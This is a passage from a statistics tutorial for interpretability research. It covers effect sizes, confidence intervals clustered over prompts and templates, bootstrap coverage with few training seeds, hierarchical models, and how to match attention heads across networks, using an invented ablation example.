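The argument against standardising applies to most ablation and patching experiments. Logit differences, accuracy and rates of behaviour already have units that readers can interpret, and when the size of the original behaviour matters, a researcher can report the fraction removed. If a team ablates thirty heads in one network with the same prompts, dividing every effect by the intact network's standard deviation doesn't change their order. Paired d can wrongly rank a smaller effect above a larger one because the smaller effect varies less across prompts. A head whose ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a paired d of 1.5, while one that lowers it by 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.2 has a paired d of 0.92.

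Standardising makes more sense for activations along a direction, as in the neurofeedback experiments, because doubling the length of the vector that defines the direction doubles every raw effect. The same applies to scores from probes and from models trained to rate answers. A good compromise is to divide the raw effect by the unmodified network's standard deviation on a fixed, public set of texts. This gives effects a common scale that doesn't depend on each experiment's prompts or on how the intervention changes the spread. The points scale that Baldelli and colleagues used for neurofeedback is similar.

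A meta-analysis can reasonably combine values of d from studies of the same behaviour if the studies drew their prompts from similar sources and used the same standardiser. If one study used a single template and another used real user requests, the combined value would partly reflect the difference between the prompt sets. Neural network researchers often have a better option than psychologists, because they can rerun published interventions on a shared set of prompts and compare the raw effects.

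Some network experiments do have a natural standard deviation. If a researcher draws prompts at random from real conversations, the spread across them describes how much actual requests differ. The variation between training seeds is also a property of the training method. Dividing an effect by that variation shows whether a change to the method matters more than retraining with a new seed, though the estimate is very rough with only three runs.

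## Confidence intervals over prompts in a single network

Most intervention studies test many prompts on only one network, so the easiest confidence interval to compute is across prompts. This interval is too narrow if the prompts are not independent.

### Levels of repetition

A researcher can repeat an intervention experiment at several levels, and the interval at each level answers a different question.

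| What the researcher redraws | Question the interval answers |
|---|---|
| Sampled outputs | How large is the effect on exactly these prompts? |
| Prompts | How large is it on other prompts from the same templates? |
| Templates | How large is it when the task is worded in other ways? |
| Fitted directions | How large is it if the steering vector comes from new examples? |
| Trained networks | How large is it in other networks of the same design? |
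| Model families | How large is it in networks of other designs? |

Each interval treats as fixed everything the researcher did not redraw. Rerunning an experiment on the same prompts therefore measures only the noise from sampled outputs. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without randomness and get 50 and 52 right. Every rerun gives the same two scores, but a score of about 50 would typically shift by 5 with a fresh set of questions. The narrower interval from reruns is appropriate only when those questions are all that matters, as in a driving test with a published list of questions.

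### The paired interval

In network B of the invented example, ablating the head lowers the logit difference by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across 100 prompts. The standard error is 0.12, as in network A, so the 95% interval is

$1.0 \pm 1.96 \times 0.12$, or 0.76 to 1.24.

This interval is paired because it uses each prompt's own drop. If the team had treated the intact and ablated outcomes as two separate groups, each with a standard deviation of 2.0, the standard error would have been $\sqrt{2.0^2/100 + 2.0^2/100} = 0.28$ and the interval would have been 0.45 to 1.55.

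*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired intervals for comparing two language models on the same questions. These intervals work equally well for comparing one model with and without an intervention. The earlier formula for the variance of a difference still holds when standard errors replace the standard deviations, so a reader can calculate the paired interval from a paper that reports only the two separate standard errors and the correlation between the outcomes.

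When the model samples its outputs, the researcher should average the answers to each prompt and compute the standard error from those averages. In an example by Miller with right-or-wrong answers and evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. If the answer is a single token, the researcher can use its probability directly, which removes the noise from sampling answers.

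Lowering the temperature also removes the noise, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour being measured. It can also turn noise that averaging would remove into differences between questions. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the smallest variance that averaging could reach.

### Pseudoreplication

Pseudoreplication means counting observations as independent when they largely repeat one another. *Pseudoreplication*, from Statistics Done Wrong, describes a trial that measures the blood pressure of each of 100 patients on ten days. A patient with naturally low blood pressure contributes ten low readings, so the 1,000 readings give much less information than one reading from each of 1,000 patients would.

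The mistake is common in neuroscience, where researchers often treat cells from one animal as separate subjects. *Sounding the alarm on pseudoreplication*, in The Transmitter, discusses a review of mouse studies, more than half of which had at least one figure with this problem. With three mice per group and six cells per mouse, the mistake can produce a p-value of 0.05 when the correct value is 0.33.

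Pseudoreplication is even easier with a network. Suppose the team ran each of its 100 prompts ten times with greedy decoding. It would have 1,000 drops, and the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.038 instead of 0.12, even though the nine extra copies of each drop add no information.

Prompts from one template are a milder case. "When John and Mary went to the office" and "When Tom and Anna went to the office" are different inputs, but a network probably processes them in much the same way. A group of similar prompts like these is called a cluster.

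### Clustered standard errors

How much clustering matters depends on the within-template correlation $\rho$, which is roughly the share of the variance in the drops that comes from differences between templates. If each template supplies $m$ of the $n$ prompts, the variance of the mean drop is

$\text{Var}(\bar D) = \dfrac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,]$

Without clustering, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. The factor in brackets is larger than 1 because each drop is correlated with the $m-1$ others from its template. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect.

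Suppose the 100 prompts for network B come from 10 templates with 10 prompts each, and the correlation within a template is 0.3. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$, so the standard error rises from 0.12 to $0.12\sqrt{3.7} = 0.23$. The 100 prompts provide about as much information as 27 independent ones.

The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because ten templates give only a rough estimate of how much templates differ. The conventional choice, according to *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022), is the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. For ten templates the multiplier is 2.26, and the interval becomes 0.48 to 1.52. With the same correlation and the same 100 prompts, other numbers of templates would give these intervals:

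| Templates | Prompts per template | Design effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.76 to 1.24 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.73 to 1.27 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.63 to 1.37 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 0.48 to 1.52 |
| 5 | 20 | 6.7 | 0.14 to 1.86 |

Even an unlimited number of prompts from the same ten templates would reduce the standard error only from 0.23 to 0.21.

When all templates have equally many prompts, the simplest method is to average the drops within each template and treat the ten averages as ten observations. In this example the averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.73, and $0.73/\sqrt{10}$ is again 0.23. For templates of unequal size, Miller's paper adapted a formula from the social sciences to language-model evaluation. Applied to drops, it is

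$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \dfrac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$

The inner sum adds the deviations within cluster $c$ before squaring. If a template's drops are all above average, their deviations add up to a large number, whereas unrelated deviations mostly cancel.

Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H and 3.05 times on DROP, two reading tests with several questions per passage. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the invented example is realistic, at least for scores. The software library *evalci* (2026) computes paired and clustered intervals of this kind.

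Per-prompt effects may be less clustered than scores, because pairing also removes differences in difficulty between templates. The correlation within templates should therefore be estimated from the effects rather than the scores. In the steering experiments by Gao and colleagues, clustering widened the intervals by only 9% to 30% on average.

Miller's formula gives values that are slightly too small when there are few clusters. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) describe the usual correction in *Cluster-Robust Inference*. For a simple mean, it multiplies the variance by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of clusters. With ten templates, omitting this correction and using 1.96 as the critical value would give an interval of about 0.57 to 1.43. Its coverage would be about 90% instead of 95%, even if the template averages were normally distributed.

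A researcher may also have to choose what counts as a cluster. Ten templates might belong to three broader sentence types. Clustering by template would make the interval too narrow if templates of one type behave alike, but three clusters are too few for a reliable estimate. MacKinnon and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb of using the level that gives the largest standard error, which is cautious but sometimes makes the interval wider than necessary. They also suggest recomputing the estimate with each cluster left out in turn. Readers should know if removing one template changes the mean drop a lot.

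### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap redraws whole templates instead of single prompts. For network B, it works as follows:

1. Compute the drop on each prompt and record the prompt's template.
2. Draw ten templates at random from the original ten, with replacement. Some will come up more than once and others not at all.
3. Take all the prompts from each drawn template, including them twice if the template came up twice.
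4. Compute the mean drop over these prompts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the means.

Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean. It is more useful for the fraction of the behaviour removed, which step 4 computes as the ratio of the means.

Redrawing templates does not make up for having too few. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many variants of each school maths problem. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from different numbers of templates and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the score on the full set.

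| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, an interval calculated without accounting for the templates missed the true score about half the time. It was no wider than the interval from 100 templates, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the result. The cluster bootstrap had much better coverage, but it was still too low, probably partly because Qiu divided the ten templates among three levels of difficulty, leaving only three or four at each level.

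Clustering was severe in this test because templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance. Qiu found a much lower correlation, typically about 0.03, among coding tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified. Even so, the bootstrap's coverage was only 53% with two projects and zero with one, since redrawing a single project always returns the same tasks.

Qiu corrected the ordinary interval by estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same tasks, and multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage for single-attempt scores to between 93% and 98% in the clustered designs. A team with few templates could similarly use the correlation from an earlier ablation experiment that had many. But the correlation varied between systems in Qiu's data, and for an ablation it probably also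 depends on the component, so the team should state that it is assuming the earlier value applies.

### Rates and small samples

For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual interval for an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent responses is

$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$

An interval computed from the standard error relies on a normal approximation that fails near 0% and 100%. If a steered model produces no blackmail in 20 responses, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 responses can't rule out blackmail. With one case in 20, the lower limit is below zero.

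The Wilson interval avoids both problems. Like Fieller's method for ratios, it tests every candidate value. It keeps each rate $\theta$ for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that would apply if $\theta$ were true:

$(\hat p - \theta)^2 \le 1.96^2\,\dfrac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}$

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before seeing the data. If all rates are equally plausible under the prior, then after $k$ cases in $n$ responses the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$. The 95% interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior.

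| Cases in 20 responses | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| 1 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| 10 | 28.1% to 71.9% | 29.9% to 70.1% | 29.8% to 70.2% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods in simulations. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples.) They drew true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, since resampling a data set of 20 failures can only produce failures. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the intended coverage at every sample size.

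The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over all rates, and the error is far larger for rare behaviours. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 100 responses contains no cases 37% of the time, and the interval then runs from 0% to 0%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions. Clustered standard errors gave poor coverage in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters did well throughout. This comparison favours the Bayesian method, because its prior matched the distribution that generated the data. In further simulations without that match, its coverage was generally at least as good as the normal approximation's.

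Their advice mostly doesn't conflict with Miller's, which relies on the central limit theorem, because Miller's benchmarks have thousands of questions. The simulations use right-or-wrong scores, so they are not evidence against the interval of 0.76 to 1.24 for a mean drop in logits. For that kind of mean, 100 independent prompts are normally enough for the central limit theorem to work well, unless a few extreme drops dominate. For a rate from fewer than a few hundred responses, the Wilson interval is safer and just as easy to compute.

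The Wilson interval applies to a single rate, but an ablation's effect on accuracy is a difference between two rates on the same prompts. Suppose that, on 100 prompts, an ablation makes 5 right answers wrong and corrects none. The paired normal interval for the change in accuracy is −9.3 to −0.7 percentage points, which excludes zero. But only five answers changed, and if changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability that all five would go the same way is 1/16, or about 0.06. The evidence is therefore weaker than the interval suggests. If the ablation instead makes 25 right answers wrong and corrects 20 wrong ones, accuracy again falls by 5 points, but the interval is −18.2 to 8.2. Reporting the number of changes in each direction lets readers distinguish these cases.

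### What an interval over prompts leaves out

Even the clustered interval for network B, 0.48 to 1.52, does not contain network C's mean drop of 1.6, because an interval over prompts leaves out the variation between training seeds.

The interval also leaves out the error in the steering vector, which is itself estimated from a sample of texts. Gao and colleagues built each of their main vectors from up to 2,048 pairs of texts, froze it, and resampled only the test items to compute their intervals. Those intervals therefore don't include how much the effect would vary if the vectors were built from different texts. A researcher can include this variation by repeatedly resampling the text pairs, rebuilding the vector and measuring its effect. A check that takes less compute is to fit one vector on each half of the pairs and compare their effects.

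Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a response contains blackmail or how sycophantic it is. Random errors by this judge add to the spread between prompts and so widen the interval, but consistent errors shift the estimate itself. Suppose a judge detects 90% of blackmail and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses. If steering lowers the true rate from 20% to 10%, the measured rate falls from 22% to 13.5%, a drop of 8.5 points instead of 10. Collecting more responses narrows the interval around 8.5 points but does not correct the bias. Steering may also change the judge's error rates by changing the style of the responses, so the measured rate could change even if the behaviour did not.

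Gao and colleagues had three language models judge 918 responses on a scale from 0 to 10. Vectors meant to increase hallucination, the confident assertion of false claims, raised the average score by 1.45, 1.49 or 1.84 points, depending on the judge. The judges nearly agreed on sycophancy, with increases of 1.01 to 1.08 points. People also scored 180 of the responses without knowing which were steered. The judges' median score was within one point of the human score 82% of the time. The researchers computed 12 steering effects from both sets of scores, and 10 had the same sign in both.

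## Confidence intervals with only a few trained networks

A claim about what a network design tends to learn needs a confidence interval over trained networks, with each network counted as one observation, because an interval over prompts describes only one network. According to *Position* (2026), most circuit analysis studies a single model, often at a single point in its training. Such a study can't produce an interval over networks, because one network gives no information about how much networks differ. Two or three networks are enough to compute one, but it is usually very wide, and the common shortcuts make it too narrow.

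### Three intervals from the same data

In the invented example, ablating the head lowers the logit difference by 0.7, 1.0 and 1.6 in the three networks. The average drop is 1.1, and three methods give very different 95% intervals for it.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| t interval over the 3 networks | −0.04 to 2.24 |
| Percentile bootstrap over the 3 networks | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| All 300 drops treated as independent | 0.96 to 1.24 |

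The t interval starts from the standard deviation between networks, 0.458, which gives a standard error of $0.458/\sqrt{3} = 0.265$. As with a small number of templates, the multiplier comes from the t distribution. With three networks there are 2 degrees of freedom, and the multiplier is 4.30:

$1.1 \pm 4.30 \times 0.265$, or −0.04 to 2.24.

Pooling the 300 drops gives a standard deviation of 1.25 and a standard error of $1.25/\sqrt{300} = 0.072$. This is pseudoreplication, because it treats the 100 drops from each network as independent. If the true standard deviation between networks were 0.458, the resulting 95% interval would contain the true mean only about 40% of the time. Adding prompts makes the problem worse, because with 10,000 prompts per network the pooled interval would shrink to 1.09 to 1.11 while the estimate still depended on the same three networks.

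The t interval includes zero even though the ablation clearly lowers the logit difference in all three networks. This is because the interval is for the average effect over all the networks that this training procedure could produce, and three values are not quite enough to rule out an average near zero, or one above 2.

Confidence intervals can be much wider when computed over training runs than over images. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) evaluates explanations of networks that estimate where a person is looking. One of its intervals was about ±0.58 degrees when computed over five training runs, but only ±0.10 degrees when computed over images. In another comparison, with three runs, the interval over images excluded zero, but the test over runs was far from significant. The two methods agreed after two more runs were added.

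*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) computed two confidence intervals for an effect of 0.0037 measured across five seeds. Averaging over the seeds and resampling only the participants gave an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075. Resampling the seeds as well gave −0.0031 to 0.0128, and the paper reports a null result.

### How the interval shrinks with more networks

The half-width of a t interval is the multiplier times the standard deviation, divided by $\sqrt{n}$. It shrinks as $n$ grows because the multiplier falls and $\sqrt{n}$ rises. The last column below assumes that the mean drop stays at 1.1 and the standard deviation at 0.458.

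| Networks | Multiplier | Half-width in standard deviations | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 | −3.02 to 5.22 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | −0.04 to 2.24 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 0.53 to 1.67 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 0.77 to 1.43 |

Adding the third network makes the interval 3.6 times narrower, almost entirely because the standard deviation becomes less uncertain, though it is still poorly known. If the drops are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.458 from three networks gives a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.88 for the true standard deviation.

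The assumption of normality matters most when there are too few networks to check it. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their training seed. Most had similar accuracy, but a minority were clearly worse, and the worst was 8 percentage points below the median. A random sample of three such networks would include none of the worst 5% about 86% of the time, and the interval calculated from that sample would not show that bad runs exist. A paper with few networks should therefore report the value for each one.

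Readers may also care about a single new network and not the average. The 95% prediction interval for the mean drop in a fourth network adds that network's own variation:

$1.1 \pm 4.30 \times 0.458 \times \sqrt{1 + 1/3}$, or −1.18 to 3.38.

An average over seeds can be stable even when individual runs vary. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared compression methods in eight settings, with five seeds each. In three settings, the better method differed between seeds, but the ranking by five-seed average stayed the same in more than 95% of resamples.

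### Why the bootstrap fails with three networks

The percentile bootstrap, the ordinary form of the bootstrap, here redraws whole networks and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages. With three networks there are only $3^3 = 27$ equally likely draws. The draw that picks network A three times gives the lowest possible average, 0.7. It has probability 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at the bottom, so the lower limit is 0.7. The same reasoning puts the upper limit at 1.6, so with three networks the interval always runs from the smallest value to the largest.

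This range misses the true median exactly when all three networks fall on the same side of it. Each network has an even chance of falling on either side, so the probability of a miss is

$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 25\%$

and the coverage is 75% instead of 95%. If the distribution is symmetric, the same holds for the mean. With two networks the coverage is 50%.

Adding networks improves the bootstrap's coverage slowly. The bootstrap treats the observed networks as the whole population, which understates the variance of their mean by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, and it doesn't account for error in the estimated standard deviation. For normally distributed effects, a 95% bootstrap interval contains the true mean about 84% of the time with five networks and 90% with ten.

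In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained each of their main configurations with four seeds and computed intervals from all 256 possible resamples. They interpret an interval that excludes zero as agreement between those runs, not as statistical significance. Even if all four runs show an effect in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125.

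Sources give conflicting advice on the bootstrap. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends it as the default, provided one resamples runs rather than the observations within them, but warns that percentile intervals can be inaccurate for very small samples. *GraphNetz* (2026), a benchmarking library, prefers it to the t interval for scores with a ceiling, because a t interval around an accuracy of 0.99 can extend past 1. It also states that the two intervals coincide at ten seeds when scores are nearly normal, and that the bootstrap interval is tighter when scores are skewed.

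The t interval handles metrics with a ceiling poorly, but a narrower interval is better only if it still contains the true value as often as it should. With ten seeds, even when the data are normal, the bootstrap interval is typically about 18% narrower than the t interval, so its coverage is lower. For an average logit difference, which has no ceiling, the t interval is the better choice with fewer than about ten networks.

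### An exact interval for paired d

Dividing the average drop of 1.1 by 0.458 gives a paired d of 2.40 across networks. Its interval has to allow for error in the divisor as well as the mean. Suppose the mean drops of different networks are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the true effect size is $\delta = \mu/\sigma$. The t statistic is $\sqrt{n}$ times the observed paired d. Dividing its numerator and denominator by $\sigma$ gives

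$t = \dfrac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar D}{s} = \dfrac{Z + \sqrt{n}\,\delta}{\sqrt{V/(n-1)}}$

Here $Z = \sqrt{n}(\bar D - \mu)/\sigma$ is the error in the mean and follows a standard normal distribution. $V = (n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ reflects the error in the standard deviation and follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. $Z$ and $V$ are independent, so the ratio has a noncentral t distribution with noncentrality $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$. This distribution is the ordinary t distribution when $\delta$ is zero.

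Like the methods of Fieller and Wilson, the exact interval comes from testing every candidate value:

1. Compute $t = \sqrt{3} \times 2.40 = 4.16$, with 2 degrees of freedom.
2. Find the $\delta$ for which a t of 4.16 or more has a probability of 2.5%. This is the lower limit, −0.02.
3. Find the $\delta$ for which a t of 4.16 or less has a probability of 2.5%. This is the upper limit, 4.83.

The true effect size could therefore be anything from zero to about twice the estimate. The lower limit, like that of the t interval, falls just below zero because the t statistic of 4.16 is just short of the critical value of 4.30. Hedges' correction lowers the point estimate to 1.35 but does not change these limits, because they are already limits for the true $\delta$.

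The R function *d_single_t_t* calculates this from the t statistic and sample size. The German article *Die Berechnung des Konfidenzintervalls für die Effektgröße Cohen's d* provides R programs that work from means and standard deviations.

A common shortcut uses an approximate variance for d:

$\text{Var}(d) \approx \dfrac{1}{n} + \dfrac{d^2}{2(n-1)}$

The first term comes from error in the mean and the second from error in the standard deviation. For the three networks, the variance is 0.33 + 1.44 = 1.77, so the standard error is 1.33 and the interval is −0.21 to 5.01, which is fairly close to the exact interval. The approximation gets worse for very large effects because it forces the interval to be symmetric. For a d of 10 from three networks, it gives 0.1 to 19.9, whereas the exact interval is 1.5 to 19.3.

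Entering the wrong $n$ causes a much larger error than the approximation does. With 300 in place of 3, the formula gives an interval of 2.18 to 2.62, which would make a very imprecise estimate look precise.

The calculation is simpler if the standardiser is the spread between prompts, 2.0, because that number is estimated from hundreds of outcomes and its error is small compared with the error in the mean drop. Dividing the limits of the t interval by 2.0 gives an approximate interval of −0.02 to 1.12 for the d of 0.55.

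### Resampling networks and prompts together

The t interval over networks treats the prompts as fixed, because all three networks ran the same 100. To include both kinds of variation, many researchers use a two-level bootstrap. For the invented example, it works as follows:

1. Draw three networks at random from the three, with replacement.
2. Draw 100 prompts with replacement, or whole templates if the prompts come from templates.
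3. Use the same list of prompts for every drawn network, since the real networks also shared their prompts.
4. Average all the resulting drops.
5. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

The method became known through MultiBERTs, which Sellam and colleagues released in 2022. MultiBERTs is a collection of 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained with a different seed. Knopov and Shvai describe the accompanying Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples seeds and test examples jointly to compute confidence intervals for differences between models.

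A year earlier, Agarwal and colleagues had recommended a bootstrap over runs for reinforcement learning, where researchers often train only a few agents per task. Their bootstrap is stratified, meaning that it draws runs separately within each task. Averaging over many tasks makes the result more stable, but the factor of $(n-1)/n$ still applies within every task. With three runs per task, the 95% interval for an average over many tasks would cover the true average only about 89% of the time.

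Knopov and Shvai tested the coverage of the two-level bootstrap by simulating two training methods with no true difference between them. Each simulated run scored the same 4,000 items. The outcome was the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random item of one kind above a random item of another. They varied the number of runs and the size of the seed effect, and simulated each setting 1,000 times.

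| Method | Seed effect | Runs per training method | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling items only | Dominant | Any number tested | About 0.53 |
| Two-level bootstrap | Dominant | 2 | 0.835 |
| Two-level bootstrap | Dominant | 5 to 8 | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| Two-level bootstrap | Similar to item noise | 2 to 12 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Two-level bootstrap | Small | 2 to 12 | 0.98 to 1.00 |

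Intervals that ignore the seeds have a coverage of about 0.53 however many runs there are, because averaging over more runs brings the estimate closer to the true value but also narrows the interval.

The two-level bootstrap makes two errors with opposite effects on the interval's width. Resampling few runs understates the seed variance, by half with two runs and by a third with three. Resampling runs and items independently counts the noise specific to one run's response to one item about three times. The interval is too wide when this noise is large, and too narrow when it is small because too little offsets the understated seed variance. When Knopov and Shvai reduced this noise by making the runs' scores on each item more alike, coverage fell to 0.725 with two runs and was still only 0.897 with five. The good coverage in the table from five runs upwards therefore depends partly on the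 two errors cancelling.

An ablation study will probably do worse than the table suggests, because it has only one group, while two runs per training method gives four networks in total. In the invented example, prompt noise is also small compared with the differences between networks, so the two-level interval is again about 0.7 to 1.6, with roughly the same 75% coverage.

For three runs or fewer, Knopov and Shvai recommend the Welch interval, a t interval for two groups whose spreads may differ. They compared two methods of training an image model, with two runs of each, and the methods' average AUROCs differed by 0.006. The 95% bootstrap interval for this difference was −0.005 to 0.016. The Welch interval was −0.032 to 0.043, more than three times as wide, even though it was only a 90% interval.

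### Adding the variances

A t distribution can also cover both sources of variation. One estimates the variance from prompts, adds the variance from networks and uses the multiplier for the number of networks:

$SE^2 = V_{\text{prompts}} + \dfrac{s^2}{n}, \qquad \bar D \pm t_{n-1}\,SE$

Here $V_{\text{prompts}}$ is the variance of the overall mean drop when one resamples the prompts and keeps the networks fixed, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the networks' means.

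Suppose that in the invented example a prompt's drops in any two networks are correlated at 0.5. Averaging each prompt's drop over the three networks then gives a variance between prompts of 0.96, so $V_{\text{prompts}}$ is 0.0096. The network part of the variance is $0.21/3 = 0.07$. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.0796} = 0.28$, and the interval is −0.11 to 2.31.

This interval is only slightly wider than −0.04 to 2.24, because networks account for nearly 90% of the variance. If the prompts come from templates, $V_{\text{prompts}}$ has to be the clustered variance, which could be several times as large. The sum slightly overestimates the variance, because noise specific to one network and one prompt contributes to both parts. With only a few networks, that is a much smaller problem than an interval with 75% coverage. The formula can be computed in a spreadsheet.

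### Hierarchical models and priors

A hierarchical model, or mixed model, describes all 300 drops at once. The drop on prompt $i$ in network $j$ is

$d_{ij} = \mu + a_j + b_i + e_{ij}$

where $\mu$ is the average effect, $a_j$ is how far network $j$ departs from it, $b_i$ is how far prompt $i$ does, and $e_{ij}$ is what remains. The model estimates a variance for each of these three departures. It is useful when the networks ran different numbers of prompts, or when the data have further levels.

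Fine-tuning often adds such a level. Each MultiBERTs model also exists in several versions that share their pretraining but differ in fine-tuning seed, and these versions form a cluster. Knopov and Shvai found that the fine-tuning seed accounted for more of the variance in accuracy than the pretraining seed on all three tasks they examined. An experiment that varies only one of these seeds will miss part of the variation.

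A hierarchical model doesn't solve the problem of having too few networks. It still estimates the variance of $a_j$ from three values, and some software then computes the interval with 1.96. In the invented example, that would give 0.58 to 1.62, with a coverage of about 81% instead of 95%. Software that adjusts the degrees of freedom gives a result close to the t interval.

A Bayesian analysis adds priors for the average effect and for the standard deviation between networks. With the standard uninformative prior, the 95% interval for three networks is the same as the t interval, −0.04 to 2.24. An informative prior can make it much narrower. In the table below, the prior for the average effect is still uninformative, but the team's hypothetical prior for the standard deviation carries as much information as nine earlier networks.

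| Prior estimate of the standard deviation between networks | 95% interval for the average drop |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 to 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| 1.0 | −0.08 to 2.28 |

The data are the same in every row. The prior supplies 8 of the 10 degrees of freedom for the standard deviation, so it largely determines whether the interval excludes zero. Such a strong prior is reasonable if the team has nine earlier networks with a similar ablation. It is hard to justify if its standard deviation comes from a different task, because seed effects can vary widely between tasks. In the MultiBERTs data, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs with the same training recipe was 0.2 percentage points on one task and 6.1 on another. A Bayesian paper with three networks should therefore report the interval under several priors, including a vague one.

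### The same component in another network

All these calculations assume that the three drops measure the effect of the same intervention. It is easy to give every patient the same dose of a drug, but the team had to decide which head in network B corresponds to the head in network A.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways components of different networks can correspond. They may perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, occupy similar layers, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions in the space of weights. Trott considers only shared function strictly necessary. The list omits an attention head's number within its layer because that numbering is arbitrary.

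To test the idea, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. The data covered nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token.

In almost every network, the heads began attending strongly to the previous token after roughly 1,000 training steps. The average correlation between the curves of two networks was 0.99 when they were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. The heads' position varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

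A team that ablated layer 3 in every seed would therefore remove the head in some networks and miss it in others, so the standard deviation between networks would reflect differences in both the head's importance and its location. Trott's study measured attention patterns without intervening, so it doesn't show how much the effect of ablating these heads varies. Attending to the previous token is about the simplest thing a head can do, so more complex components may well be less consistent.

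Interventions suggest that networks with similar accuracy can rely on different numbers of heads. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. They patched chosen heads from a prompt with a different answer and counted how often the model switched to that answer. Runs with similar accuracy needed one, two or at least three heads to carry the answer reliably. In one pair, the run with 99% accuracy needed one head and the run with 97% needed five. The average effect of patching a single head across such runs would describe few of them well, even if its confidence interval were correct.

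Matching can fail even when researchers try to align whole networks. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), the effects of ablating ten components in one small network did not predict their effects in networks from other seeds, even after alignment. A small effect in a second network may mean that the component matters less there or that the match is poor, and it can be hard to tell which. In the invented example, network A's drop of 0.7 could have either explanation. Reporting the quality of each match next to the effect helps readers judge between the two.

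Dropping networks without a good match changes what the average measures. Suppose the team trains a fourth network and finds no matching head in it. Leaving that network out keeps the average at 1.1, but only for networks that have such a head. Counting it as a drop of zero gives an average of 0.83 and an interval of −0.23 to 1.88. Either choice is defensible if the paper reports that one network in four had no match. Restricting a study to heads that match well may also bias it towards less important ones. Bali and colleagues, who retrained most of their designs 50 times, found that in deeper layers the less stable heads tended to matter more than others in the same layer.

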